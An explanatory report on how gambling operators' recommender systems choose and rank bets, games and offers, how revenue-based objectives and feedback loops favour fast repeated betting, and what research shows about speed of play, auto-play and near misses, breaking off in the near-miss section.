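# How recommender systems promote repeated betting, and how they could be constrained

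## Betting products, gambling harm and recommender systems

The Council of Europe's *Risks and harms associated with online gaming and gambling* (2024) defines gambling, roughly, as staking something of value on an uncertain outcome in the hope of gain. Online gambling includes sports betting, slots, roulette, bingo and poker on a website or app. The company licensed to offer these products is the operator. Each customer plays through a personal account, so the operator has a record of every deposit, bet and withdrawal. It also controls the screen on which the next bet appears. A recommender system can use that record to choose what the screen shows. Recommender systems are software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as products in an online shop or films on a video service. In gambling, the items are games, bets and bonuses. The software learns what holds a person's attention,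 and the effects of using it to choose which bets that person sees depend partly on how a bet makes money for the operator and partly on what counts as harm.

### What the operator keeps

Over a very long run of play, a casino game pays out less in winnings than it takes in stakes. The share of stakes it pays back is the return to player, and the remainder is the house edge. A slot game with a return to player of 96% has a house edge of 4%. The theoretical loss is the house edge multiplied by the total amount staked. Someone who plays 500 spins of such a game at £1 each stakes £500 and has a theoretical loss of £500 × 0.04, or £20.

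A customer can stake the £500 after depositing only £50, by winning some spins and staking the winnings repeatedly. The edge applies to every stake, including those made with winnings, so the expected loss of £20 is 4% of the stakes but 40% of the deposit. The speed of a game matters so much because a small edge adds up to a large loss when bets come quickly.

Actual results vary around the theoretical figure. A sports betting operator builds its edge into the odds, but a run of results can go for or against it. FanDuel, a large American operator, kept about 7% of stakes in Massachusetts in October 2025 and about 13% in November, according to its *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026). Over the seven months to April 2026 it kept 11.5% of stakes there, or $157.3 million of $1.362 billion.

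Researchers use theoretical loss because it removes this luck. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* describes it as the most stable measure of gambling intensity, meaning how heavily a person gambles. It is also better than counting bets, because a count treats a 10p spin and a £10 spin alike. But the review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* records the objection that people who play blackjack badly lose faster than the assumed edge implies. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, a randomised trial, abandoned theoretical loss as its main outcome because many customers in its sample gambled very little, and it judged net loss (stakes minus winnings) to be more stable in that case.

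Net loss is also the source of the operator's revenue. In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission has operators report gross gambling yield, which is stakes plus any other income directly from the gambling, minus winnings. Its *Regulatory returns guidance* gives the example of a customer who stakes £100 over a month and wins £20. The yield is £80, which is also the customer's net loss. In poker and on betting exchanges, customers play against each other and the operator takes a fee, so as a group they lose the amount of the fee.

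Promotions can make an operator's yield differ from what its customers lose. If the operator in that example returns a tenth of the loss as cashback, the customer is down £72 but the yield stays at £80, because the Gambling Commission treats cashback as a cost of doing business. Free bets, by contrast, can reduce yield. The customer stakes nothing, so a £50 cash win counts as a yield of minus £50. Profit is what remains of yield after costs such as wages, taxes and advertising. Once these adjustments are made, revenue from betting matches customers' combined losses, so any software that an operator tunes to raise that revenue is also tuned to increase those losses.

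That alone does not make the revenue harmful. A person who can spare £20 and enjoys the evening has paid for entertainment, much as a cinema-goer does. FanDuel's *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko’s Request for Information* (2026) likewise calls its sportsbook "an entertainment experience" that the company wants customers to enjoy for years.

### Harm, and two ways of identifying it

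Gambling harm is the damage that gambling does to a person's life or to the lives of people nearby. The Council of Europe lists damage to physical and mental health, relationships, work, education and finances. These harms often occur together. A gambler who borrows to cover losses may hide the debt from a partner, sleep badly and start missing work, and the partner is harmed too. Gainsbury, Black and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Internet Gambling Harms Using Behavioral Science*, cite a demonstrated relationship between consumer debt and gambling problems, and they name depression and suicidal behaviour among the mental health issues that researchers into online gambling should study. A relationship of this kind does not show which problem causes the other. Depression, for example, can be a cause or a result of gambling, and a recommender could do damage in either case.

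Surveys usually measure problem gambling with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions about the previous twelve months. Some cover behaviour, such as betting more than one could afford or going back another day to win back lost money (known as chasing losses). Others cover consequences, including money trouble, stress and guilt. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", so totals run from 0 to 27, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling.

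The cut-off is a convention, and people who score below it can still suffer real harm. Someone who almost always chases losses, almost always bets more than they can afford and sometimes borrows to do it may score 7 and fall just short, while someone who answers "sometimes" to eight of the nine questions scores 8 and counts as a problem gambler. The index also doesn't directly measure harm to the gambler's partner or children.

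The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-11, defines the clinical diagnosis of gambling disorder by impaired control over gambling, a growing priority for gambling over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause significant impairment in family life, work or another important area, and normally be evident for at least twelve months. A clinician makes this diagnosis, whereas a PGSI score comes from a questionnaire that a person can fill in alone in a few minutes, and a high score is a reason for further assessment. For less severe cases, the ICD-11 has a separate category, hazardous gambling, which covers gambling that appreciably raises the risk of harm to the gambler or others, even if no harm has happened yet.

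The term "problem gambling" is used for more than one of these. *An Integrative Review of Transparency for Safer Gambling* (Wang, Bush-Evans and colleagues) ties it to the most severe harms, for instance a PGSI score of 8 or more, and warns that the label can stigmatise people and lead readers to underestimate the wider range of risks. *Deep technologies for responsible gambling* (Cardoso, Barroso and colleagues, 2026) uses it more loosely, for harmful patterns that may or may not reach the clinical threshold. The difference matters when an operator says that its software can detect problem gambling, because identifying people with a high PGSI score is not a diagnosis. The operator also cannot look up the harm in its own records, which show stakes and deposits but not, for example, rent arrears.

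### How a recommender picks the next item

Most recommenders collect data on users' behaviour, select candidate items, predict how the user will respond to each one, and then rank the results. Casino operators have published little about how they do this. *Personalized Contest Recommendation in Fantasy Sports*, by Srilakshmi, Kothari and colleagues (2025), describes in detail the system these engineers built at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company. Players pay an entry fee to join a contest, pick a team of real athletes and compete for a shared prize pool. These contests differ from slot machines and from bets against a bookmaker, but the software's task is very close to ordering casino games, because it must choose which of many paid products to show on a small screen.

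Each time a player joins a contest, the system records the player, the contest, the match and the time. From this history it computes the average and highest entry fee the player paid, the prize money won and the number of contest types tried over the last three, seven and thirty days. Other measures compare the player's history with a particular contest, for example by counting how many contests with the same entry fee the player has joined in the last five days.

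*Selecting candidates.* When the player opens a cricket match in the app, the system gathers the live contests for that match. A casino with thousands of games would usually need a rougher filter at this stage to cut the catalogue to a few hundred titles worth scoring.

*Predicting a response.* A neural network gives each contest an affinity score for each player. The engineers trained it on pairs of contests, one of which the player had joined more often than the other. For each pair the training error is

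max(0, 1 − *s*(more joined) + *s*(less joined)),

where *s* is the score. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the error is 0.5, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. Once the more-joined contest leads by a full point, the error is zero and that pair needs no further correction. "Affinity" sounds like enjoyment, but what the network learns here is which contests a player tends to join. The training pairs hold no information about whether the player could afford the fee, or was glad afterwards to have paid it.

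*Ranking.* The system sorts the contests by score and shows the top ones in a part of the page headed "Specially For You". The app receives the ranking within 10 milliseconds and requests a new one when, for example, a contest fills up and needs replacing. The system updates the behavioural summaries behind the scores only once a day, so joining a contest at noon does not change the player's scores that afternoon. Srilakshmi and colleagues plan to add data from the current session, which would remove that delay. Each contest the player joins is added to the history that shapes later rankings.

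A betting app can use the same four steps to arrange the game tiles in its casino lobby, the casino's opening screen. The order of the tiles determines which games a customer sees without scrolling. The app can also use these steps to suggest bets beside a football match, to decide who receives a bonus such as a free bet and how large it is, and to choose which notifications to send to a customer's phone. Gainsbury and colleagues describe messages that promote a bet matching the user's profile with words such as "people like you bet on…".

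Chat assistants are newer, and it is less clear whether they count as recommender systems. FanDuel's AceAI finds sports statistics and turns a request typed in ordinary language into a betslip, a bet ready to place. FanDuel says it designed the assistant not to give recommendations or betting advice. By that description AceAI is not a recommender, but it lets customers turn an idea into a bet more quickly, and an operator could make a similarly built assistant suggest bets.

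It is hard to tell from outside how much of this goes on. In UNLV International Gaming Institute's *The State of AI in Gaming 2026* (2026), 83 gambling companies rated their AI activity in five business areas. Customer-facing work made up 18.2% of the weighted total, behind technology and security at 24.5% and product development at 24.0%. In a separate survey, regulators most often named customer-facing work as the main area of AI activity. Only 11 of the 83 companies were online operators, so the industry figures are a poor guide to what betting apps do, though the regulators may be mistaken.

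### Products, offers and protection

"Personalisation" in gambling can mean any of three activities. Personalising products means choosing which games or bets a customer sees first, as the Dream11 system does with contests. Personalising offers means deciding who gets a bonus or an advertisement, and on what terms. According to MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (2026), DraftKings, another large American operator, trains a model on customers' betting records to target advertisements. The company denies wrongdoing, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). Personalising protection means deciding who gets a warning, a spending limit or a call from staff.

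FanDuel's Real-Time Check-In, launched in 2025, is meant to protect customers. A machine-learning model projects what a customer would normally deposit. When a deposit breaks the pattern, the app asks the customer to review it and consider a lower amount or a limit on future deposits. If the deposit is a higher multiple of the projection, the customer must lower it or set a limit. FanDuel explains the mechanism in its letter to Congress but gives no results from which to judge how much it helps.

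Recommending products, allocating bonuses and protecting customers can all draw on the same records. Suppose a customer who usually deposits £20 deposits £200 one night after a string of losses. A product recommender may treat this as a preference for higher stakes and move the expensive tables up the lobby. A model that allocates bonuses may classify the customer as valuable and worth a matched-deposit offer. A protection model may treat the deposit as a warning sign. The responses differ because the models predict different things from the same data, for different purposes. Cardoso and colleagues make the general point that the technology that intensifies engagement through personalisation could also help to prevent harm early.

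If the operator runs the models separately, their outputs can also conflict, and a customer may receive both a prompt to slow down and a bonus for continuing to gamble on the same evening. Gainsbury and colleagues suggest connecting the models by automatically blocking promotions for customers who show signs of risk, so that the protection model overrides the offer model. This would not change the lobby, where the customer could still find the expensive tables at the top.

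## How a ranking objective turns attention into repeated bets

Dream11's contest recommender ranks contests by how likely a player is to join them. A betting app could use the same system but rank its products by something else, such as the money each one is likely to bring in. A recommender's objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune it to maximise. Changing the objective can reverse the order of a menu even when the customer, the products and the predictions stay the same.

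### Five scores and an invented menu

The simplest score is click probability, the chance that a customer who sees a product will open it. Multiplying it by the number of bets in a typical visit gives the expected number of bets placed. Multiplying again by the average stake gives the expected amount staked, and multiplying that by the house edge gives the operator's expected revenue:

revenue per display = P(click) × bets per visit × stake × house edge

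The last three terms together are the theoretical loss for one visit, so the score is that loss times the chance that the customer opens the product. Customer lifetime value, the fifth candidate, is the revenue an operator expects from a customer over all future visits, minus costs such as bonuses.

The menu below and its figures are invented for illustration. It offers one customer a lottery ticket, a bet placed before a match, a slot game and a run of micro-bets, which are bets on the next small event in a live match, such as the next pitch or point.

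| Product (invented figures) | P(click) | Bets per visit | Stake | House edge | Bets per display | Staked per display | Revenue per display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 0.30 | 1 | £2 | 50% | 0.3 | £0.60 | £0.30 |
| Pre-match bet | 0.40 | 2 | £10 | 5% | 0.8 | £8.00 | £0.40 |
| Micro-bets | 0.20 | 40 | £5 | 8% | 8 | £40.00 | £3.20 |
| Slot game | 0.15 | 600 | £1 | 4% | 90 | £90.00 | £3.60 |

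A recommender that maximises clicks ranks the pre-match bet first and the slot last. One that maximises revenue ranks the slot first and the micro-bets second, although those two products get the fewest clicks. Repeated betting explains the reversal. The house edge does not, since the lottery ticket has by far the highest edge but ranks last on revenue. A customer who opens the slot has a theoretical loss of £24 for the visit, compared with £1 for one who opens the lottery ticket or the pre-match bet. The slot would therefore tie with the pre-match bet on revenue even if customers opened the slot only once in 60 displays and the pre-match bet 24 times in 60.

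Ranking by bets placed or by amount staked produces the same order as ranking by revenue. "Engagement" is therefore an ambiguous target in gambling. A team that optimizes for it will promote the slow products on this menu if it measures engagement in clicks, but the fast ones if it measures it in bets.

The result depends on the 600 spins. If people who opened the slot stopped after 50, its score would fall to £0.30, level with the lottery ticket. Customers may also differ widely from the average. Suppose nine people in ten play 400 spins and the tenth plays 2,400, which still averages 600. Personalised scores would be £2.40 for the nine and £14.40 for the tenth, so the nine would see micro-bets at the top of the menu and only the tenth would see the slot first. The formula also counts all of a product's revenue as a gain, even if the customer would have spent the same money on another product.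 To measure the true gain, an operator has to estimate uplift, the change in behaviour compared with what the customer would have done anyway.

Maximising lifetime value can instead mean taking less from customers each month so that they stay longer. An operator that earns £60 a month from a customer who leaves after two months collects £120, while £15 a month for a year comes to £180. FanDuel recently faced some of this trade-off between revenue and retention. *FanDuel Q4 Handle Growth Slows, But The Reason Isn’t Prediction Markets* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that its revenue rose 33% on a year earlier in the last quarter of 2025, while the total staked barely grew. Peter Jackson, chief executive of FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, attributed the slowdown to American football bettors who had lost so often that they gave up. The Irish Times' *Betting giant Flutter forecasts 2026 profit far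 below estimates on US challenges* (2026) reports that the company also blamed a lack of famous names in the late stages of the season and FanDuel's poor handling of its "generosity strategy", meaning the bonuses that keep customers betting.

This is an executive's account to investors, and it mixes several causes. The damage came from bad luck on match results, not from a recommender. Still, the account suggests that an operator can lose money by winning from its customers too fast. That gives the operator a reason to keep customers active, but not necessarily solvent. A customer who borrows to keep betting adds to lifetime value for as long as the borrowing lasts.

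### What operators and suppliers say they maximise

Even regulators seem to know little about how betting apps use AI. *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to survey how every sportsbook it licenses uses AI. The commission presumably would not need a survey if it already had this information.

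The fullest published formula comes from paid fantasy sports. Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, describe a second Dream11 system, which in live use maximised

reward = 0.5 × Δengagement + 0.5 × Δretention + 1.0 × Δrevenue

Each Δ is an uplift over the standard catalogue of contests. Engagement is activity shortly after the player sees the catalogue, retention is a short-term measure of whether players stay, and revenue is the total entry fees the player pays. Agrawal and colleagues say the weights follow "strategic business requirements". The formula has no term for what players lose or whether they can afford it.

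The system that pursues this reward is a bandit, an algorithm that tries options, records the reward from each and shifts towards the best while still testing the others. The engineers sorted some of Dream11's contests into four groups. For each group, the system could make the contests larger, make them smaller or leave them unchanged, so it had 81 possible catalogues to choose from. It chose using information about the coming match and the player, including the player's recent transactions, past winnings and predicted likelihood of leaving. This system changed which contests were available to join, while a ranking system can only reorder them.

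In a randomised test on 6 million users in February and March 2025, revenue rose 0.42%. After Dream11 extended the system to all its users in May, the gain was 0.51%. The number of daily users changed by 0.05% and 0.1% respectively, both statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the extra money came from existing users, who paid about 0.4% more in entry fees on average. That is a small change for one person, but across a platform of Dream11's size, Agrawal and colleagues call it "a very significant business improvement".

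The contest recommender at the same company had a different aim. Srilakshmi and colleagues write that much of the page around it is "business-optimized", while the "Specially For You" section serves player engagement. Their live test shows that a ranking method can do well on engagement but poorly on revenue. For six weeks, they gave three groups of a million players each a different ranking method and gave a fourth group of a million no ranking method. A ranker built from decision trees beat a simple ordering by prize money on contests joined and entry fees paid, but did poorly on gross gaming revenue, the part the company keeps. One possible reason is that Dream11 kept a smaller share of the fees on the contests this ranker promoted. The neural network that Srilakshmi and colleagues preferred did better on all three measures, serving both engagement and revenue.

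A third Dream11 model, which ranks upcoming matches on the home page, learns from clicks. Padalkar (2026), in *Driving Engagement in Daily Fantasy Sports*, tested it on past data from 250,000 users, and its top-ranked match was the one the user went on to click about 64% of the time. Without the urgency features, such as the minutes left before entries close, the figure dropped to 38%. On the invented menu, clicks favour the slow products, so a click-trained model looks harmless there. In the app, though, the click leads to a page of paid contests, which uses other models with other objectives.

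Padalkar's list shows only matches that start within 24 hours. This focuses attention and keeps the computation manageable, but it also avoids tying up a user's entry fee in a distant match, "thus preserving user liquidity for other matches". The money comes back sooner, so the user can spend it on another match. This design choice is separate from the training formula, so an auditor who examined only the model's objective would miss it.

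Fewer published systems recommend actual bets. *Sports Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, cites a 2018 workshop paper by De Pessemier and colleagues on recommending matches to bet on. The clearest statement of purpose is in *Product Recommender Systems in Sports Betting* (Kiss, 2021), a master's project for a company that supplies betting platforms worldwide. Its goal was "to increase the player's betting activity without affecting the winning chances". The recommender suggests what to bet on, such as the number of goals in a match, and leaves the choice of outcome to the player. The odds stay the same, but extra bets still add to the player's theoretical loss.

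Kiss used matrix factorisation, which describes each player and each type of bet with a short list of numbers and adjusts those numbers until they match who bet on what. To test the model, Kiss replayed ten days of real bets from early 2021 in order. Before each bet, the model ranked suggestions for that player. Kiss then recorded how high the real bet ranked and updated the model with it. The model did better throughout than a list of the most popular bets. Developers of slot recommenders can run a similar test by hiding one game from each player's history and checking whether the system recommends it.

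Tests of this type measure how well software predicts what people did without seeing its suggestions. They cannot show that the suggestions would lead anyone to bet more, though Kiss states as an assumption that they would. Only a live experiment with a control group can show that, and the published experiments of this kind are from fantasy contests.

FanDuel's *Machine Learning Engineer*, a job advertisement, asks for someone to build "feedback loops for our flagship recommender systems" and says the work contributes to the "revenue-driving backbone of the company". Srilakshmi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on FanDuel's fantasy sports recommender that, according to its title, explains how the company "boosts conversions and revenue at scale". These sources show the recommenders' purpose but not the formula. Figures that companies give investors have the same limitation. DraftKings (2026)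 reported that revenue per monthly paying customer rose 21% to $131 in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because its sportsbook kept a larger margin. The company wants to increase this figure, but it may have no direct connection with how the app sorts its games.

Suppliers publish more, because they have products to sell. *AI Game Recommendations*, a blog post by the software company Certainly, lists gains that it credits to real-time recommendation: 25% more spins per slot session, 25% more revenue per player and 35% more turnover, each attributed to another company or report. If the first figure held for the slot on the invented menu, a visit would grow from 600 spins to 750 and its theoretical loss from £24 to £30. Optimove, a marketing software company, describes an operator that emailed new users a selection of popular games chosen automatically, and measures the success by the amount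 bet.

These claims deserve heavy skepticism, because the vendors choose which cases to publish and Certainly doesn't explain how its figures were measured. The Dream11 experiments, with millions of users and a control group, found a gain of half a percent. The comparison isn't quite fair to the vendors, because Dream11 measured its bandit against a catalogue that staff had been improving for years, and at first let it alter only the size of some contests. Still, a gain fifty times as large needs better evidence than a figure in a table. The lists are more useful as a record of what operators want to buy, since vendors would not advertise extra spins per session unless they expected operators to want them.

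Some proposals go beyond choosing among products. *Research and Innovation Project for Moobifun*, an undated plan for a gaming company, proposes using machine learning to recommend game parameters and payouts "in order to retain the players". The plan does not show that such a system ever ran.

Cardoso and colleagues conclude from the literature that gambling operators use AI to optimise engagement and maximise revenue. This seems right as a description of the industry's general aim, and DraftKings reportedly uses AI to choose whom to target with promotions. The narrower claim that large casino and betting apps rank the products in their lobbies by something like expected revenue per display, and so push slots and micro-bets upwards, is still an inference from the incentive, the arithmetic and the practice of a neighbouring industry. An operator could refute it by publishing its ranking objective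 and the share of displays that each type of product receives.

### How a recommender produces its own evidence

Customers can click only on what the app displays, and they tend to click on what is near the top. Suppose 30% of visitors open the game in first place and 3% open the game in tenth, regardless of which games they are. After 1,000 visits, the first game has 300 clicks and the tenth has 30. A model retrained on those counts will rate the first game ten times as attractive and keep it in first place, even though the two games are equally appealing.

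Padalkar reports that Dream11's early attempts to rank matches by their past conversion rates "created severe feedback loops" and gave new matches too little exposure. A list of popular games, such as the one in Optimove's emails, can create the same kind of loop because being listed makes a game more popular.

Bandit algorithms partly solve this problem because they keep trying other options. But they learn which product earns the most reward, so if the reward is revenue, they will find the high-revenue product sooner. On the invented menu, for example, a simple bandit might show its best product 90% of the time and pick at random from all four the other 10%. Once it has learned the averages, it shows the best product in 92.5% of displays and each of the others in 2.5%.

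If the recommender's objective is revenue, it favours the slot, which gets about 139 clicks per 1,000 displays while the other three products together get about 22. The slot therefore receives 86% of all clicks. If the objective is clicks, the recommender favours the pre-match bet, and the slot gets only about 4 of 386 clicks, or 1%. The customers in the two cases have identical tastes, but anyone looking at the click records would conclude that one group loves slots and the other barely plays them. A second model trained on those records, for instance to choose what to put in an email, would repeat the mistake. This makes it hard to assess the defence that an app merely gives customers what they like, because the app's earlier choices helped produce the evidence of what they like.

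The loop also speeds up with use. *A Study on Enhancing User Engagement by Employing Gamified Recommender Systems* (Fallahi Rahmatabadi, Bastanfard and colleagues, 2025), which reviews apps other than betting apps, notes that points, badges and leaderboards make people more active, and that the extra activity gives the recommender more data. A betting app that rewards customers with points for playing would likewise get both more activity and more data.

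Unlike a simple bandit, reinforcement learning values each choice by its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less. If each step into the future cuts a reward's value by a tenth, a choice that earns 1 now and 1 at each of the next three steps is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or 3.44, which is more than a choice that earns 2 at once and nothing afterwards. So the software earns more reward by showing things that bring people back.

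*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) shows how engineers can measure return visits and reward a recommender for them. Their system, FeedRec, chose products for an endless shopping feed. Its reward was a weighted sum of clicks, scroll depth, and a return score equal to a constant divided by the time between two visits. They included the return score because they reasoned that people return sooner when they are satisfied with what they saw.

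That is a fair guess in a shop, but it can be badly wrong in gambling. If the constant is 24 and time is measured in hours, a customer who enjoys a bet on Saturday and returns the following Saturday scores 24 ÷ 168, or 0.14. A customer who loses £100 at eleven at night, closes the app and comes back ten minutes later to win it back scores 144, about a thousand times as much. Chasing losses would therefore be one of the most highly rewarded patterns, and a system that learned from these scores would favour whatever it had shown before the quick returns, even if it had no representation of addiction.

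Not every quick return is a bad sign. People also come back at half-time, or because a friend has sent them a tip. The time between visits is not enough to tell these returns from worrying ones, so an operator would need other information, such as how deposits change after losses.

It is uncertain how far betting companies have adopted this approach. Zou and colleagues worked with shopping data from JD.com, a Chinese retailer. The nearest counterpart in paid gaming is the retention term in the Dream11 bandit. Agrawal and colleagues say this term predicts whether players stay in the long run, but they don't disclose what it measures, and they found no significant change in daily users. Srilakshmi and colleagues also planned to add bandits to their contest recommender. Mistaking compulsive customers for satisfied ones is therefore a predictable failure of a published method, but establishing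 how often it happens would require comparing rewards in an operator's logs with later signs of harm.

### From a feed to a first deposit

These systems only work on people who have accounts. People often come to betting through another company's recommender, in a social feed or video stream. In August 2026 Meta, which runs such feeds, agreed to pay American states $17.1 billion to settle claims that its platforms are addictive. CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* (2026) reports that at least one lawyer, Jennifer Hoekstra, already saw sports betting as the next target.

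Operators appear in the feed mainly by buying advertisements. In a job advertisement, FanDuel tells applicants that they will see the marketing team's work "on your feed" and during big games. It describes its television channel as "Transactional TV", with horse racing broadcasts that also carry promotions for its other products and "playful retention tactics". *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026) classes betting promotions as behavioural advertising, the practice of choosing adverts for people from data on what they have done.

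A gambling operator's revenue objective affects the feed through the amount it bids for adverts. According to the consultancy McGaw, a FanDuel manager explained that the company projects the lifetime value of its customers and uses the projection to set how much it will pay to acquire one. Social platforms commonly sell advertising space by auction, so an operator can bid more to reach people it expects to be worth more. In a hypothetical case where one in fifty people who click an advert go on to deposit, and a depositor has a projected lifetime value of £300, the operator can pay up to £6 per click. For a group with a projected value of £1,200, it can pay up to £24 and outbid most other advertisers. If the platform's software gives the space to advertisers who bid high and whose adverts people click, gambling adverts will tend to reach the people from whom operators expect the most revenue,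 even if the software has no information about gambling.

Operators sometimes contact people before they have decided to bet. Eventable, a company that sells calendar marketing, describes how FanDuel's fantasy sports business put "Add to Calendar" buttons on social media, on its website and in emails during the basketball playoffs. Fans who pressed one could get reminders for their favourite team's games. FanDuel wanted to find new users and bring back old ones. Fans ask for a fixture list, but the reminders also let the operator reach them on their phones when they can bet on a game.

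Once the person has an account, the operator's own recommender can take over. Optimove's client emailed new users over six days, when an operator has little or no betting history for them, so the software recommended whatever was popular among existing players. Sports customers may then move on to the casino. Certainly's list includes an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the share of sports customers who also play casino games, which it attributes to BetMGM, another American operator. On the invented menu, that is the step from a pre-match bet worth £0.40 per display to a slot worth £3.60. If the claim is roughly right, most of the return on a football advert may come from casino games that weren't in the advert.

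These accounts document the separate steps, but they do not establish how many people go through all of them, or how many would have opened a betting account without the adverts. An operator's count of depositors who had clicked an advert would overstate the effect, because people who follow betting tips and live scores are more likely both to see the advert and to bet anyway. To measure the effect soundly, the operator would withhold the adverts from a random group and compare that group's first deposits, and then its losses over the following months, with everyone else's. Advertisers routinely make the first comparison to find out whether their spending pays. Comparing losses as well would take little more than the account records the operator already keeps.

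## The product features most closely tied to harm

On the invented menu, the slot game earned the most revenue per display because a customer who opened it placed 600 bets. Researchers call the design features that affect how many bets people place structural characteristics. They include a game's speed, the stakes it allows and how it displays results. Some of these features may also do harm. The evidence varies widely between features, and most of it concerns how people bet in a single session, because debt and distress take much longer to appear.

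### Speed

Event frequency is the number of betting opportunities in a given time. Griffiths and Auer (2013), in *The irrelevancy of game-type in the acquisition, development, and maintenance*, compare a weekly lottery draw with a slot machine that allows 15 spins a minute. People can overspend on the lottery by buying a hundred tickets for one draw, but then they have to wait a week for the next one. A slot player learns the result of each bet within seconds and can bet again immediately after a loss.

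*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviews several explanations of why fast play might be harmful. Fast, rhythmic play can absorb gamblers so deeply that they lose track of their surroundings, which some find a relief from everyday distress. It also delivers more wins per minute, which appeals to people who respond strongly to rewards, and leaves little time to take in a loss and reconsider.

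Harris, Gous and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, tested whether faster play makes it harder for gamblers to hold back. They gave 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems £20 to play a simulated slot machine, with 1.5, 3 or 4.5 seconds between spins. Players had to press a key to spin when the on-screen button was green, and not press it when the button was red. They held back less reliably at the faster speeds. The task measures control over a hand movement, which differs considerably from deciding to close an app after losing £200.

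The clearest experiment on how much money people gamble is by Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*. They gave £4 each to 1,002 people in the UK who had played online roulette before, to play a commercial roulette game with a maximum stake of £2. One group played at normal speed and the other could spin only once every 60 seconds. The slower group gambled less money in total, because any increase in bet size was too small to offset the smaller number of spins. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* notes that the slower group spent more time gambling, so an operator that measured engagement in minutes would have recorded an increase.

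Delays much shorter than a minute between spins have had less effect. Harris and Griffiths describe an experiment by Sharpe and colleagues with 779 gamblers in Australian venues, where slowing machines from 3.5 to 5 seconds per game made no detectable difference to time spent, bets placed or money lost. In a laboratory study by Ladouceur and Sévigny, 43 people without gambling problems played at intervals of either 5 or 15 seconds. The faster group played more games and underestimated how many they had played, but did not spend more time or money.

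People with gambling problems may react more strongly to faster games. Linnet and colleagues compared 15 Danish gamblers with severe problems and 15 without. On a slot machine with two seconds between games, nine of those with severe problems kept playing until the researchers told them to stop, compared with one of the others. With three seconds between games, six and three did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The samples were tiny, but the result is a reason not to rely on averages across all players.

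Records from real accounts also show a large gap between fast and slow games. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour*, analysed more than a billion bets by 43,731 customers of a European online casino. Sessions on games with less than 11.79 seconds between bets averaged 241 bets, while sessions on slower games averaged 39. Much of this is simple arithmetic, since more bets fit into the same half-hour. It also says little about money. Multiplying the bets that fit into an hour by the average stake and the house edge gives a rough theoretical loss per hour for each type of game in their data:

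| Game | Seconds between bets | Average stake | House edge | Theoretical loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots | 6.1 | €1.15 | 4% | €27 |
| Video poker | 10.0 | €5.10 | 2% | €37 |
| Blackjack | 15.4 | €14.89 | 2% | €70 |
| Roulette | 20.3 | €10.95 | 3% | €58 |
| Live roulette | 54.2 | €27.83 | 3% | €55 |
| Live blackjack | 76.6 | €49.83 | 3% | €70 |

Customers lose the least per hour on slots, because they bet so much less on each spin. Slots can still be harmful, since sessions lasted 67 minutes on average, compared with 36 for live blackjack, and a loss of €27 can hurt one customer more than a loss of €70 hurts another. A few very large bets also pull up the averages for table games. Still, a recommender that measured risk only by speed of play would steer customers towards games on which the average player loses more than twice as much per hour.

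### Play without a stopping point

Online slots lack the natural break that comes when a football match or lottery draw ends. The next spin is ready as soon as the last one finishes, and players can stake their winnings again at once. With auto-play, they can start a run of up to 100 spins with one tap.

Auto-play could increase gambling or reduce it. It may help players drift into a long session without making further decisions, or let them run several games at once. But it also separates the action from the reward, which should weaken learning, and the industry has argued that choosing a number of spins in advance gives players more control.

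*Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines* (Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner, 2024) reports a test of auto-play at ATG, a licensed Swedish operator. ATG added the feature to 40 of its slots for a limited period and left 40 similar slots unchanged. The researchers used earlier betting and the unchanged slots to estimate what would have happened without auto-play. By this estimate, customers staked about 7% to 9% more on the slots with auto-play than they would have without it. The number of spins may also have risen by about 3%, but that result disappeared under some statistical assumptions.

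The effect on net losses was unclear, with a plausible range from a fall of about 30% to a rise of more than 20%. A few big wins can easily hide a change of 8%. Because auto-play doesn't change the house edge, theoretical loss should rise in line with stakes. A more serious problem is that ATG assigned the feature to games rather than to customers. If some players moved from the unchanged slots to those with auto-play, the comparison would exaggerate the growth in gambling. Giving the feature to randomly chosen accounts would avoid this, but ATG's software could allocate features only by device.

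Continuous play also gives habits time to form. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes an experiment by Ferrari and colleagues in which 60 students who had never played slots made 200 spins on each of three visits. As they gained practice, they played faster and changed their stakes less often. *Winning and losing in online gambling* found, using data from real accounts, that people place their next bet sooner after a loss than after a win. The data had no neutral result for comparison, so people may be speeding up after losses, pausing to enjoy wins, or both. If they are speeding up, a game that lets them bet again immediately does nothing to limit it.

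### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. It may feel like progress, but on a slot machine it gives the player no useful information about the next attempt, whereas a basketball shot that hits the rim can help the player adjust. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot encourages further play at no cost to the machine's owner. Some machines show near misses more often than chance would, by weighting their reels so that symbols next to the jackpot come up frequently.

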